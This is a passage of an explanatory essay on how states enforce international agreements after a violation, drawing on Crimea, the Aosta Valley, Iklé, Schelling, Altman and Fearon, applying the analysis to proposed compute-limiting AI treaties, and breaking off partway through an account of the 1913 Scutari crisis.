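# Enforcing international agreements on fast-moving technology after one party has broken them

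## What does it mean to enforce an agreement after a violation?

To enforce an international agreement after a violation, other states act to stop, undo or punish the violation. They must do this themselves because states have no common government above them. A court may rule on the matter if the violator accepts its jurisdiction, but other states still have to carry out the ruling. States usually keep their agreements, which they use to fix borders, cap arsenals and ban whole classes of weapon. Enforcement is an old problem in diplomacy and arms control, and proposals to limit the most capable AI systems by treaty now raise it for a technology that changes within months. As of late November 2026 no such treaty exists, only a dialogue and an incident channel between the United States and China.

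Russia's seizure of Crimea illustrates the choices that follow a violation. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia took control of the Crimean peninsula, and within three weeks Russia had declared it Russian territory. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. The other signatories could try to force Russia out, penalise it for staying, or accept the annexation. They imposed sanctions and refused to recognise the annexation, but Russia kept Crimea.

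Such a move is usually called a *fait accompli*, a change that one party makes unilaterally and presents as finished, so that the others must reverse it or live with it. Most research on these moves concerns land, but the term covers other actions too. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a standard example. A state that completes a forbidden weapons test also creates a fait accompli.

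A *settlement* is an agreement among several states that sets out who may hold, build or do what, and *reversal* means restoring the situation that the settlement prescribed. Punishment penalizes the violator but leaves it with what it gained. In practice the two overlap. Sanctions that end when the violator withdraws are a means to reversal, whereas sanctions that stay on regardless only punish the violation (and perhaps deter other states from trying the same thing). A *joint response* is one in which several parties take measures together and share the burden. The other parties rarely declare that they accept a violation; instead, they keep protesting while they resume trade and diplomacy with the violator.

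### Finding out, and making a state undo what it has done

*Verification* is finding out whether the parties are keeping to the agreement. States want it before they sign because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It treats enforcement as a separate subject. Knowing about a violation changes nothing by itself, as the strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in 1961. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its draft treaty's methods for catching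 covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

Writers on AI sometimes use "enforcement" more broadly, to include technical controls that make a violation impossible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two designs on this basis. In the first, a mechanism on AI chips lets states check each other's compliance, and a state that breaks the rules faces retaliation by other means, which would probably include the others ceasing to comply as well. In the second, the parties write a common set of rules and enforce them directly. The penalty in the first design also harms the states that impose it, because they too are in more danger once everyone has stopped complying.

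A threat made before a violation works differently from one made after it. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep a state from starting something. *Compellence*, a term proposed by the economist Thomas Schelling, uses threats or force to make a state stop or undo something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling says the difference lies in who has to move first. A state that deters can prepare its response, for example by laying a minefield, and wait indefinitely. A state that compels has to start an action that will stop only when the opponent gives way, and that it can itself bear until then. It also has to set a deadline that gives the opponent enough time to comply, but not so much that complying becomes unnecessary. Finally, it has to settle how far the opponent must retreat and credibly assure it that retreating one mile will not bring a demand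 for a second.

The United States tried this with France in 1945. French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and France meant to annex it as a "minor frontier adjustment". France announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge its troops as a hostile act. Expelling them by force would have wrecked Allied unity, and argument achieved nothing. President Truman then told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French left because they depended entirely on those supplies. According to Schelling, the pressure worked because it was "nonhostile", building up by itself and giving French troops nothing to shoot at.

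### The chain from act to result

Reversing a forbidden act takes several steps. The other parties have to detect the act, attribute it to a government, agree that it is a violation, choose a response and carry it out, and the response has to produce the intended result. On paper, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) provides for much of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports, the UN Security Council may impose sanctions, and, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), no single state acts alone. But *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) gives an example from the 1990s of failure at nearly every step.

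Detecting violations became harder as treaties multiplied. Around 1960, a few instruments aimed at Soviet test sites might have detected a forbidden nuclear test. By around 2000, the parties had to monitor many kinds of activity in a very large number of countries, and in biology the same laboratory work can serve permitted defence or prohibited attack.

Attribution fails when the violator can deny responsibility. Schelling describes states that test a commitment by violating it, pretend the violation was accidental or unauthorised, and go further if nobody objects. The soldiers in Crimea wore no insignia, and President Putin denied that they were Russian before admitting in April 2014, after the annexation, that they were.

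Even when it is clear who carried out an act, governments may disagree about whether it was a violation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. It could not prove the charge, and Roberts reports that many allies afterwards distrusted American evidence in general. He adds that some governments must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to support punitive measures. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a government sincerely doubts the evidence or is reluctant to bear the burden of acting on it.

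Choosing how to respond to a violation reveals the parties' differing interests. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council was unanimous that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons. But by early 1998 some permanent members wanted to resume the oil trade, several resented American dominance, and the Council was too divided to back military action. China had made clear that it would not accept sanctions on North Korea. Parties that a violation does not endanger tend to stay out of the response. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed about as little in Iraq's.

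Enforcement can weaken long after the decision to enforce. In 2001 the sanctions on Iraq were still formally in force, but a growing number of states were ignoring them, and the new inspectorate that the Council had created had not yet sent an inspector into the country. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, apart from those that a change of regime made possible. His verdict on Iraq needs correcting, because American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore reversed much of its violation years earlier, but the enforcers had been unable to tell.

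If any of the five steps from detection to execution fails, the violation stands. Suppose each step succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of the others. All five then succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This number is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a violator can concentrate its effort on whichever step looks weakest. A strong enough state can reduce the number of steps by acting alone, as Truman did, but it then bears the burden alone.

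Every step also takes time. *Breakout time* is the time a violator needs from its first forbidden step to a result that others can no longer prevent. *Response time* is what the others need to detect the violation, agree on it and act effectively. They can forestall the result only if

detection + agreement + effective action < breakout time.

If the sum is larger, prevention is no longer available, and they are left with reversal, punishment or acceptance.

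### Frontier AI and the rules proposed for it

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers produce such a system by *training*, an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model performs well on its examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough suitable computers can run the model (*inference*).

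Training and running AI models both rely on *AI chips*, processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. These chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Most proposals for an AI agreement therefore regulate chips and computation (often just "compute") rather than software, since inspectors can count them.

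A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation or chip capacity above which an agreement's rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes it as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, so that everything larger needs monitoring. The common unit is the FLOP, one elementary arithmetic operation. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

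A rough calculation connects these limits to breakout time. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usually used for training. At half that speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need a little over three weeks.

### What a fast-moving technology adds

The gain from a forbidden training run may grow while diplomats argue, whereas occupied land stays the same size. A state that has trained a powerful model can use it at once, and if the model can do a substantial share of AI research, it can help develop more efficient methods that partly make up for hardware limits. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before dangerous systems exist. Once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, controls on training are no longer enough, and the parties would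 need more invasive controls on every use of the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also notes that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, while the Security Council spent most of a decade on Iraq. The growth of the gain is a conjecture about future systems, and nobody knows how fast it would be, but even modest growth would make slow deliberation more harmful than it is in a dispute over land.

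The rule can also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. At that rate, in a little over four years a run just below 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match the capability of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty banned when it came into force. A single invention can shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty responds by letting the parties change the thresholds and by restricting research into better algorithms, which is probably its most contested feature. Without such measures, a state could obtain the forbidden capability while complying with the letter of the agreement, and the others could not get past the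 step of agreeing that a violation had taken place.

The last difference is how far a violation can be reversed. France could hand back the Aosta Valley, and anyone could see that its troops had left. A state that promises to delete a set of model weights has to convince the others that no copy survives, and copies are easy to make and hide. If the violator has published the weights, deleting its own copies does not remove everyone else's. Developers already release strong models openly, and a late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put these less than a year behind the leading closed models. Researchers also keep what they have learned, whatever their government signs. Enforcement can still target chips and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cutting the power to a monitored facility is reliable even when all subtler controls fail, but they assess only technical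 feasibility and leave out sovereignty. A government that has decided to openly break the agreement controls the building and can send the inspectors home. Enforcement against an AI violation can therefore aim to take away the means of using and extending a forbidden result, but it cannot count on undoing the result itself.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions make historical cases comparable with one another and with a possible case involving AI.

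1. What had the parties promised? A vague promise lets the violator deny that it broke anything, and a promise to "consult" obliges nobody to act.
2. What did the violator do, and how fast? The answer gives the breakout time, and it shows whether there was ever a moment at which the others could have prevented the result.
3. Who could have reversed it, and at what cost to themselves? In 1945 one state controlled the supplies that the French army could not do without. Over Crimea nobody had comparable leverage, and force would have meant fighting a nuclear power.
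4. Where did the interests of the enforcers diverge? Some may gain from the violation or fear the remedy more than the offence. Others may want a *side payment*, that is, money, territory or another benefit in return for their support.
5. What followed? This covers whether the act stood and what price the violator paid, and also what other states concluded about the agreement. Roberts reports that officials from countries that had given up weapons programmes were asking in private, by 2001, whether their own restraint had been a mistake.

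## Why is a violation hard to reverse once it has happened?

When a state breaks an agreement quickly and openly, other states must decide how to respond. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, uses a robbery to explain the advantage this gives the violator. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back. Altman treats the grab as the model of a fait accompli, which he says can work only when the challenger's aims are limited.

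Someone who makes a threat has to be convincing before he gets anything, but someone who simply takes what he wants has to be convincing only when he defends it, and by then his victim would have to start the fight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand by small steps, adds that the choice between accepting a violation and reversing it changes when the violator has made a physical change, such as building fortifications, that only a direct military confrontation could undo.

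### How states have taken land since 1918

Altman sorts territorial gains by how the challenger made them, and he uses the size of the target as evidence of the strategy. He classes an attempt to conquer a whole state as brute force, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. He classes an attempt to take a small part of a state as a "land grab", his measure of the fait accompli, and Crimea is the standard example. When a state gives up land under threat, as Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, he records a coerced cession. Other researchers can apply this rule easily, but it means inferring intent from size, so a government that seized a border district expecting to fight for it would still count as having tried a fait accompli.

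In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman counts 112 land grabs that seized territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led another state to cede territory. (Manuscript versions give different totals, which the published ones supersede.) The 13 exclude successful threats made in private, but those would have to be very common to close a gap of almost nine to one.

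Both totals count only successes, so neither is a success rate. If states had attempted 224 land grabs and issued 26 public threats, each method would have worked half the time, and the gap between the totals would reflect only how often states chose each one. *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his later book *Taking Territory* from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, gives 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Dividing the 112 land grabs by these 175 attempts would not give a valid success rate, because the attempts cover a longer period and were not all small seizures, and because a state that seizes territory does not necessarily keep it.

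*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), another of Altman's articles, finds that before 1945 challengers often started a war and then occupied large territories, whereas today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war. They increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The responses on record are therefore weak partly because governments chose seizures that they expected to meet a weak response. A government that expected a strong response probably did not attempt a seizure, so its decision does not appear in the data. Earlier scholars credited a norm of territorial integrity with the decline of conquest after 1945. Altman disagrees, because seizures of small, thinly peopled and undefended places have not declined, and concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war but still try to move borders. A government considering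 whether to break any agreement has the same incentive to look for the largest gain that the others will not fight over.

A fait accompli can lead to war even when the target is well chosen, and many of the wars since 1945 began with a miscalculated one. States that lose land this way try at once to retake it in roughly two-thirds of cases. Most of those attempts succeed, because a government that expected an easy conquest tends to give up when it proves much harder. Victims presumably try more often when they expect to win, so this success rate would not apply to the cases where they don't try. They tend to hold back when the land is not vital and when restraint may bring a larger settlement or free them to deal with a more pressing threat.

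In the 36 seizures of islands that Altman counts since 1918 (28 if repeated seizures count once), no third party fired a shot to defend the victim. Only one seizure, of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. The other parties to an agreement are usually in the same position as those third parties, because a violation breaks a promise made to them but may take nothing they hold. A violation is therefore hard to reverse when reversal depends on states that have lost little themselves.

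Altman proposes one response that makes the violator face the difficult choice. If China seized the largest of the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty instead of attacking the one it had lost. China would then have to decide whether to shoot first.

### What Iklé expected to follow detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied the same problem for arms treaties, especially a ban on nuclear tests. Iklé (1960) argues in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gain. He examines four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military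 and political measures that go beyond restoration. He assesses each of them in his better-known article of January 1961, *After Detection—What?*, whose argument Roberts recounts.

Iklé thought world opinion was nearly powerless because people forget quickly. He expected more from political and economic sanctions, but only against cautious violators. He doubted that sanctions would last, because the injured government might care more about its long-term policies than about punishing something already done. He also thought sanctions would achieve little without military measures behind them.

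Threatening only to restore the military balance is a flawed way to deter violations. Suppose a state tests a new warhead in breach of a ban. If the others catch it and resume their own tests, it ends up where it would have been without the treaty. If they miss the violation or cannot agree on a response, it gains an advantage. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore put his hopes in measures that would leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, such as a sustained military build-up by the other side. He called this a "double sacrifice" because the injured states must pay for the weapons and also accept a more dangerous arms race. Such measures are unlikely to deter a violator that doubts the injured states will do both.

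Roberts revisited Iklé's article forty years later and found that the circumstances had changed fundamentally but the problem had "changed hardly at all". Governments had more tools by 2001. Treaties had acquired inspectorates and review conferences, and the Chemical Weapons Convention barred sales of certain chemicals to states that stayed outside it. Sanctions were more often multilateral, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the early 1990s. The worst offenders were also smaller states, against which military force was at least conceivable, whereas Iklé had been writing about a nuclear-armed superpower.

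But restoration, one of Iklé's four consequences, had become weaker. It depends on the injured state being able to resume the forbidden activity, and the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, was not going to rebuild its arsenal in response to Russia's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. When a treaty bans something the other parties no longer want, they cannot respond in kind. They need a penalty from another field, such as trade, which their own exporters will oppose.

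Countries that object to the same conduct may still disagree about how to penalize it. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they broke no treaty obligation, because neither belonged to the NPT. The five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted from both, but the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. A later study, the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, presents itself as a historical answer to Iklé's question about what to do after a violation is detected. It compares four cases, from German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles to North Korea.

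### When does a violation pay?

A small model shows how much each link contributes. The numbers are an illustration and measure nothing real. A violation is worth G to the violator. The other parties detect it with probability p, and once they have detected it they mount a joint response with probability q. A response takes the gain away with probability r. Whether or not it does, the response costs the violator a further amount C, for example in lost trade. On average, the violator keeps G(1 − pqr) and pays pqC, so violating pays when

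G(1 − pqr) > pqC.

Let G = 100, p = 0.9, r = 0.5 and C = 80. If the others respond jointly three times in ten (q = 0.3), the violator keeps 86.5 on average and loses 21.6, for a net gain of about 65. Rearranging the inequality shows that a violation produces a net loss once pq exceeds G/(rG + C), which here is 100/130, or about 0.77. With p at 0.9, q would have to reach about 0.85.

| Situation | p | q | r | C | Violator's expected net gain |
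|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 80 | 64.9 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 80 | 61 |
| Joint response very likely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 80 | −5.3 |
| Response always restores, no penalty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Nobody can take the gain away | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 80 | 35.2 |

Perfect detection would barely change the violator's calculation. The probabilities of detection and response enter the formula only as a product, so raising either by 10% has the same effect. But the probability of detection is already 0.9 and can rise by only a ninth, while the probability of a response could triple. If the parties cannot raise the probability of a response above 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 320, more than three times what the violator stands to gain.

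With no penalty, the formula reproduces Iklé's objection to restoration. The violator never expects a loss, and expects a gain unless detection, response and restoration are all certain. The last row applies to gains that nobody can take back, such as knowledge or a copied set of model weights. Only the penalty can then deter the violation, and at these probabilities it must exceed about 123 to deter a violation worth 100.

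The model is too simple because it treats p, the chance of detection, and q, the chance of a response, as independent. Clearer evidence can raise both if governments were hesitating because they honestly doubted the facts, but it does much less to raise q if they were using doubt as an excuse. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which make a high and automatic q dangerous.

Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of q. Governments whose land grabs failed had typically underestimated the victim's resolve and overestimated international support for themselves. The other parties therefore benefit from making their response predictable. Altman recommends tripwires, which are small forces stationed where an attacker could not avoid hitting them, and cites West Berlin as the precedent. The garrison there could not have stopped a Soviet assault, but its loss would have made it very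 hard for the Western powers to stay out. Altman warns that a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and that allied troops may not be enough but American troops may not be worth the risk.

If the aim is to reverse the violation, C must also depend on what the violator does next. In the 1990s, American leaders hinted that sanctions on Iraq would remain until Saddam Hussein was gone, even if inspectors found no banned weapons. On those terms, Iraq could not have ended the sanctions by complying.

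### Who bears the cost of reversal?

The probability of a joint response depends on how much each of the other parties values reversal and what it would cost them. Suppose that reversal costs 60 in total and is worth 30 to each of three powers. None would act alone, because it would bear a cost of 60 for a benefit of 30. If all three share the cost equally, each bears 20 and comes out 10 ahead. If one of them is indifferent, the other two must bear 30 each, so they only break even, and any overrun or casualty makes the operation a loss. One government's indifference is therefore enough to remove the reason for acting, even though the other two still want the violation undone. In 1913, after weighing interests of this kind, the European powers forced Montenegro out of Scutari but left Ottoman troops in Adrianople.

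Powers that do care may still hold back in the hope that the others will act without them. If reversal is worth 30 to each, holding back is risky, because the other two would only break even and might drop the plan. If it is worth 35 to each, two powers can gain by acting without the third. The third would net 15 by joining, but 35 by staying out while the others go ahead. If all three reason like this, nobody acts, even though each values reversal more than when it was worth 30.

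Side payments can bring in a reluctant party when the others value reversal at more than it costs. If reversal costs 60 and two powers each value it at 40, they have a surplus of 20 and can offer up to that much for the third party's vote, its bases or its help in closing a border. If each values it at 30, they have nothing to offer.

The violator can make side payments too, and it usually has more to spend. In the original example, joint action leaves each of the three powers only 10 better off, so the violator can detach one of them with a trade concession worth 11 and still keep 89 of its 100. Iraq's oil gave several members of the Security Council a comparable reason to lose interest in inspections. The violator also has more at stake, since the violation is worth 100 to it and reversal is worth 30 to each of the others. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) lists this sort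 of asymmetry in stakes and resolve among the questions to ask of every case.

A power that values reversal at more than 60 can act alone, as Truman did over the Aosta Valley. Roberts considers this option for the United States and argues that success would reassure allies and strengthen the treaties concerned. But he expects that it would also anger Moscow and Beijing and make it harder to assemble a coalition against the next violator. Acting alone therefore probably lowers q for later cases, even though it resolves the present one.

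Reversing a violation is valuable partly because it protects the agreement's future. Roberts argues that the world could explain away one unpunished violation as the result of unusual circumstances, but not two. A government that considers only the current violation will therefore undervalue the response.

### Fearon: a durable deal is harder to strike

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon connects these enforcement problems with the bargaining that comes before them. He argues that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt and then have to enforce the one they chose. Earlier theorists had mostly studied these two phases separately and had concluded that cooperation is easier when states care more about the future. Fearon finds that caring more about the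 future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach.

A standard repeated game shows the enforcement side. Two states each get 3 a year while both comply. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until the other responds, and after that both get 1 a year for good. Let δ be the value today of a benefit that arrives only after the response time has passed, as a fraction of its full value. Complying is the better choice when

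δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government that values each year at 90% of the year before meets this condition easily if the other side responds within a year, since δ is then 0.9. If the same penalty takes seven years to arrive, δ is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and the government gains by cheating. The game also assumes that the other side can still impose the penalty when it responds. If a violator can use the delay to make that impossible, even a patient government may prefer to cheat.

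But the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder it is to negotiate. Suppose two states both want an agreement but disagree about its terms, and the difference is worth 2 a year to each. Each loses 5 for every year without an agreement. If the deal will last five years, better terms are worth 10, so a state would endure at most two years of deadlock to get them. If it will last twenty years, better terms are worth 40, and a state could rationally hold out for eight. States therefore bargain hardest over agreements they expect to bind them. If nobody expects enforcement, the terms matter little and signing is easy, so a quick and friendly negotiation is weak evidence that the agreement will hold.

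Fearon's article is mainly about making agreements, but the same reasoning applies after a violation. Three powers that all want reversal still have to agree on how to split the 60. If their arrangement will set the pattern for later cases, each has a reason to hold out for a smaller share, and the violator can use the delay to make its gains harder to undo. It can also offer a new agreement that accepts what it has taken and promises good behaviour. Once the loss has happened, each of the others may prefer such an offer to contributing its share to a reversal. If violators can foresee that, they have less reason to respect the original terms.

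### Should other parties manage violations or punish them?

All of this assumes that the violator weighs gains against penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, legal scholars and former US government officials, argue that this assumption is wrong for most violations because states generally intend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and once the rules are in place, officials save effort by following them. When a state falls short, the usual causes are ambiguous language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy.

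If that is right, punishment does not address the cause of the violation. A fine does not clarify a vague clause, and it leaves a poor government with less money. The Chayeses add that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that parties rarely use the sanctions available to them, and that those they do use seldom work. They recommend managing compliance instead, through reporting, technical help, settling disputes over meaning and persistently pressing governments to explain themselves. A case under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, fits their account. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop production on schedule. Foreign donors helped pay to close the plants, and Russian production of the main chemicals ended around 2000.

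George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states comply with most treaties but argued that this is weak evidence about enforcement. Their article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) defines an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many treaties are shallow, so states comply without any threat of punishment, and counting compliant states makes enforcement look unnecessary. (The land-grab data have a similar weakness, since challengers choose the cases that enter them.) A deep agreement requires states to give up something they want. All of them gain if all comply, but each can gain even more by cheating while the others comply. Downs and his colleagues conclude that the deeper an agreement is, the stronger the punishment behind it must be.

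A numerical example from the model illustrates their claim. If the violator's gain doubles to 200 while r stays at 0.5 and C at 80, the violator keeps 100 on average, loses 80 to the penalty and is still 20 ahead, even when detection and a response are certain. A penalty that was adequate for the shallower agreement is now too small to deter a violation, however united the enforcers are.

Much of this dispute can be settled by asking what caused the violation. Where a state misread a clause or lacked the means to comply, there was no pursuit of gain to deter, and the Chayeses' methods are easier to carry out and more likely to restore compliance. Heavy penalties in such cases would mainly discourage governments from joining agreements or reporting their own mistakes. Where a government chose to violate because it judged the gain worthwhile, help and clarification let it keep that gain, and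 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right that only a loss large enough to matter will change its mind. Open faits accomplis are nearly always deliberate. Russia's annexation of Crimea, for example, cannot be explained by unclear wording in the Budapest Memorandum or by an inability to comply with it.

Under an AI agreement, a company's late or incomplete chip register would call for management, at least the first time, while a government that began a prohibited training run after the others had objected would call for enforcement. Roberts similarly distinguishes willing from unwilling states and writes that some states have signed arms-control treaties intending to cheat.

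The Chayeses' position is strongest on frequency, since honest failures probably far outnumber planned violations. But an agreement can survive hundreds of late reports and still collapse after one successful breakout. An agreement that bans something valuable is also deep by definition, because it requires parties to give up something they would otherwise pursue.

The other parties may not know at first whether a violation was deliberate, and a deliberate violator has every reason to plead confusion. An offer of help can reveal which it was, because a government that lacked the means to comply will usually accept inspectors along with the money, while one that wants to keep its gain will stall. Each round of clarification also leaves less time to respond. A fixed deadline limits that delay, but it means the parties will sometimes punish a state that was only slow.

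## Why did the great powers reverse one seizure in 1913 and accept another?

In 1913 the six great powers faced two deliberate acts of defiance within three months. Montenegro took the city of Scutari (now Shkodër, in Albania) in late April but gave it up in May. The Ottoman Empire retook Adrianople (now Edirne, in Turkey) in July and kept it. Both times the same governments dealt with one another through the same conference in London, so differences between the enforcers cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

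### The First Balkan War and the London conference

Montenegro, Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece went to war with the Ottoman Empire in October 1912 to take its remaining European provinces. According to Hall's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (2014), by early December the Ottomans held little in Europe beyond the Gallipoli peninsula, the land just west of Constantinople and three besieged cities, including Scutari and Adrianople. The six great powers (Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia) had told both sides at the outset that they would not permit any change of territory, but they dropped this position once the Balkan states were winning. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, later told Parliament that the powers had not thought it desirable to use force "to make good their original view" (Hansard, 1913).

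Ambassadors of the other five powers began meeting Grey in London in December 1912. In an August 1913 speech, recorded in Hansard's *War in Balkans*, Grey said they met because ordinary diplomacy, which worked through six foreign ministers and thirty ambassadors, was slow. One standing meeting let the powers agree faster, although the ambassadors still had to refer every decision to their governments.

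The powers also limited what they would try to settle. They agreed to reach a common position on Albania, which had just declared independence, and on the Aegean islands, and to keep the war away from Constantinople, the straits beside it and Ottoman Asia. The combatants could fight over everything else, and none of the six powers would take territory for itself. The powers' agreement with one another therefore covered Scutari but not Adrianople.

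### Scutari: a blockade, a threat and a loan

Austria-Hungary wanted a large Albania that would keep Serbia away from the Adriatic. Scutari was also the centre of Albanian Catholicism, through which Vienna had influence in the region. Russia supported Serbia and Montenegro. On 22 March 1913 the powers awarded the coast and Scutari to Albania. In compensation, they left four inland towns (Ipek, Prizren, Dibra and Djakova) for Serbia and Montenegro to divide, although many Albanians lived in the area. According to Kasmi's *Scutari crisis* (2018), Russia accepted the award of Scutari only after the powers had met Serbia's ambitions in the north-east.

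Montenegro had been besieging Scutari since October and had no part in the decision. Csaplár-Degovics's *The 1913 Austrian-Hungarian humanitarian action in Shkodër* shows from Austro-Hungarian documents that King Nikola had realised in February that he would not get the city by negotiation. His remaining option was to capture it and make the powers take it back. On 28 March the powers demanded that Montenegro and Serbia withdraw, but they did not set the deadline that Schelling considers essential to compellence. A British minister was asked on 2 April how long the two states had to comply, and he replied that the powers had named no limit of days (Hansard). Montenegro refused the demand the same day.

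The powers then sent ships. Kasmi lists twelve vessels: six from Austria-Hungary (three battleships, a cruiser and two torpedo boats), two each from Italy and Britain, and one each from France and Germany. Russia sent none. In a communiqué that Grey read to the House of Commons (Hansard, 7 April), Russia said the demonstration ought to be international and include French and British ships. If someone had to coerce a Slav state that Russia supported, Russia preferred a fleet that included its friends to Austria-Hungary acting alone. Csaplár-Degovics writes that the fleet began to gather once France had offered to represent Russia as well.

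Britain's reasons were also indirect. Grey told the Commons that his government had no direct interest in the details of the frontier and would probably have accepted any line that satisfied the powers more closely concerned. But Britain was a party to the agreement, and he believed that peace among the great powers depended on upholding it. He allowed the senior British officer to consult his colleagues about ways of applying pressure, but not to land men or bombard the coast without further orders.

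On 10 April the squadron, under Vice-Admiral Cecil Burney, began a blockade from Antivari (now Bar) to the mouth of the river Drin, as The Spectator (1913) reported that week. Serbia soon stopped helping with the siege, and Montenegro carried on alone. A press cable of 11 April, printed in a New Zealand newspaper as *Is the End in Sight?*, attributed Serbia's withdrawal to Russian advice. Montenegro's king treated the naval demonstration as a breach of the powers' neutrality, and Vienna complained that the blockade was lax.

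After a 183-day siege, Scutari's commander, Essad Pasha, agreed on 23 April to hand the city over to the Montenegrins, who let him leave with his troops and their weapons. Kasmi reports that the Montenegrins also promised to support his ambition to rule Albania and, according to sources of the time, paid him a large sum. Montenegro's king soon proclaimed Scutari his capital.

That same evening a member of Parliament argued in the Commons for accepting the result. He said it "might almost be called a cardinal rule" of diplomacy that a fait accompli should settle outstanding questions. His example was the powers' abandoned declaration of October 1912. Hansard shows that the House adjourned before he finished his speech because fewer than forty members were present.

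Austria-Hungary did not accept the result. On 2 April its foreign minister, Count Berchtold, had already told his ambassadors that Austria-Hungary would carry out the powers' decision on its own if it saw fit. Vienna had also sought a European mandate for itself and Italy to use military force, but neither Germany nor Italy supported this. After the city fell, Berchtold announced preparations for a landing in Montenegro, and in the first days of May Vienna ordered a partial mobilisation in Bosnia-Herzegovina. Italy, whose royal family was related to Montenegro's, set conditions for its support, including that there be no intervention while any hope of negotiation remained and that any attack be confined to Montenegrin territory. Csaplár-Degovics calls the terms as a whole impossible to meet.

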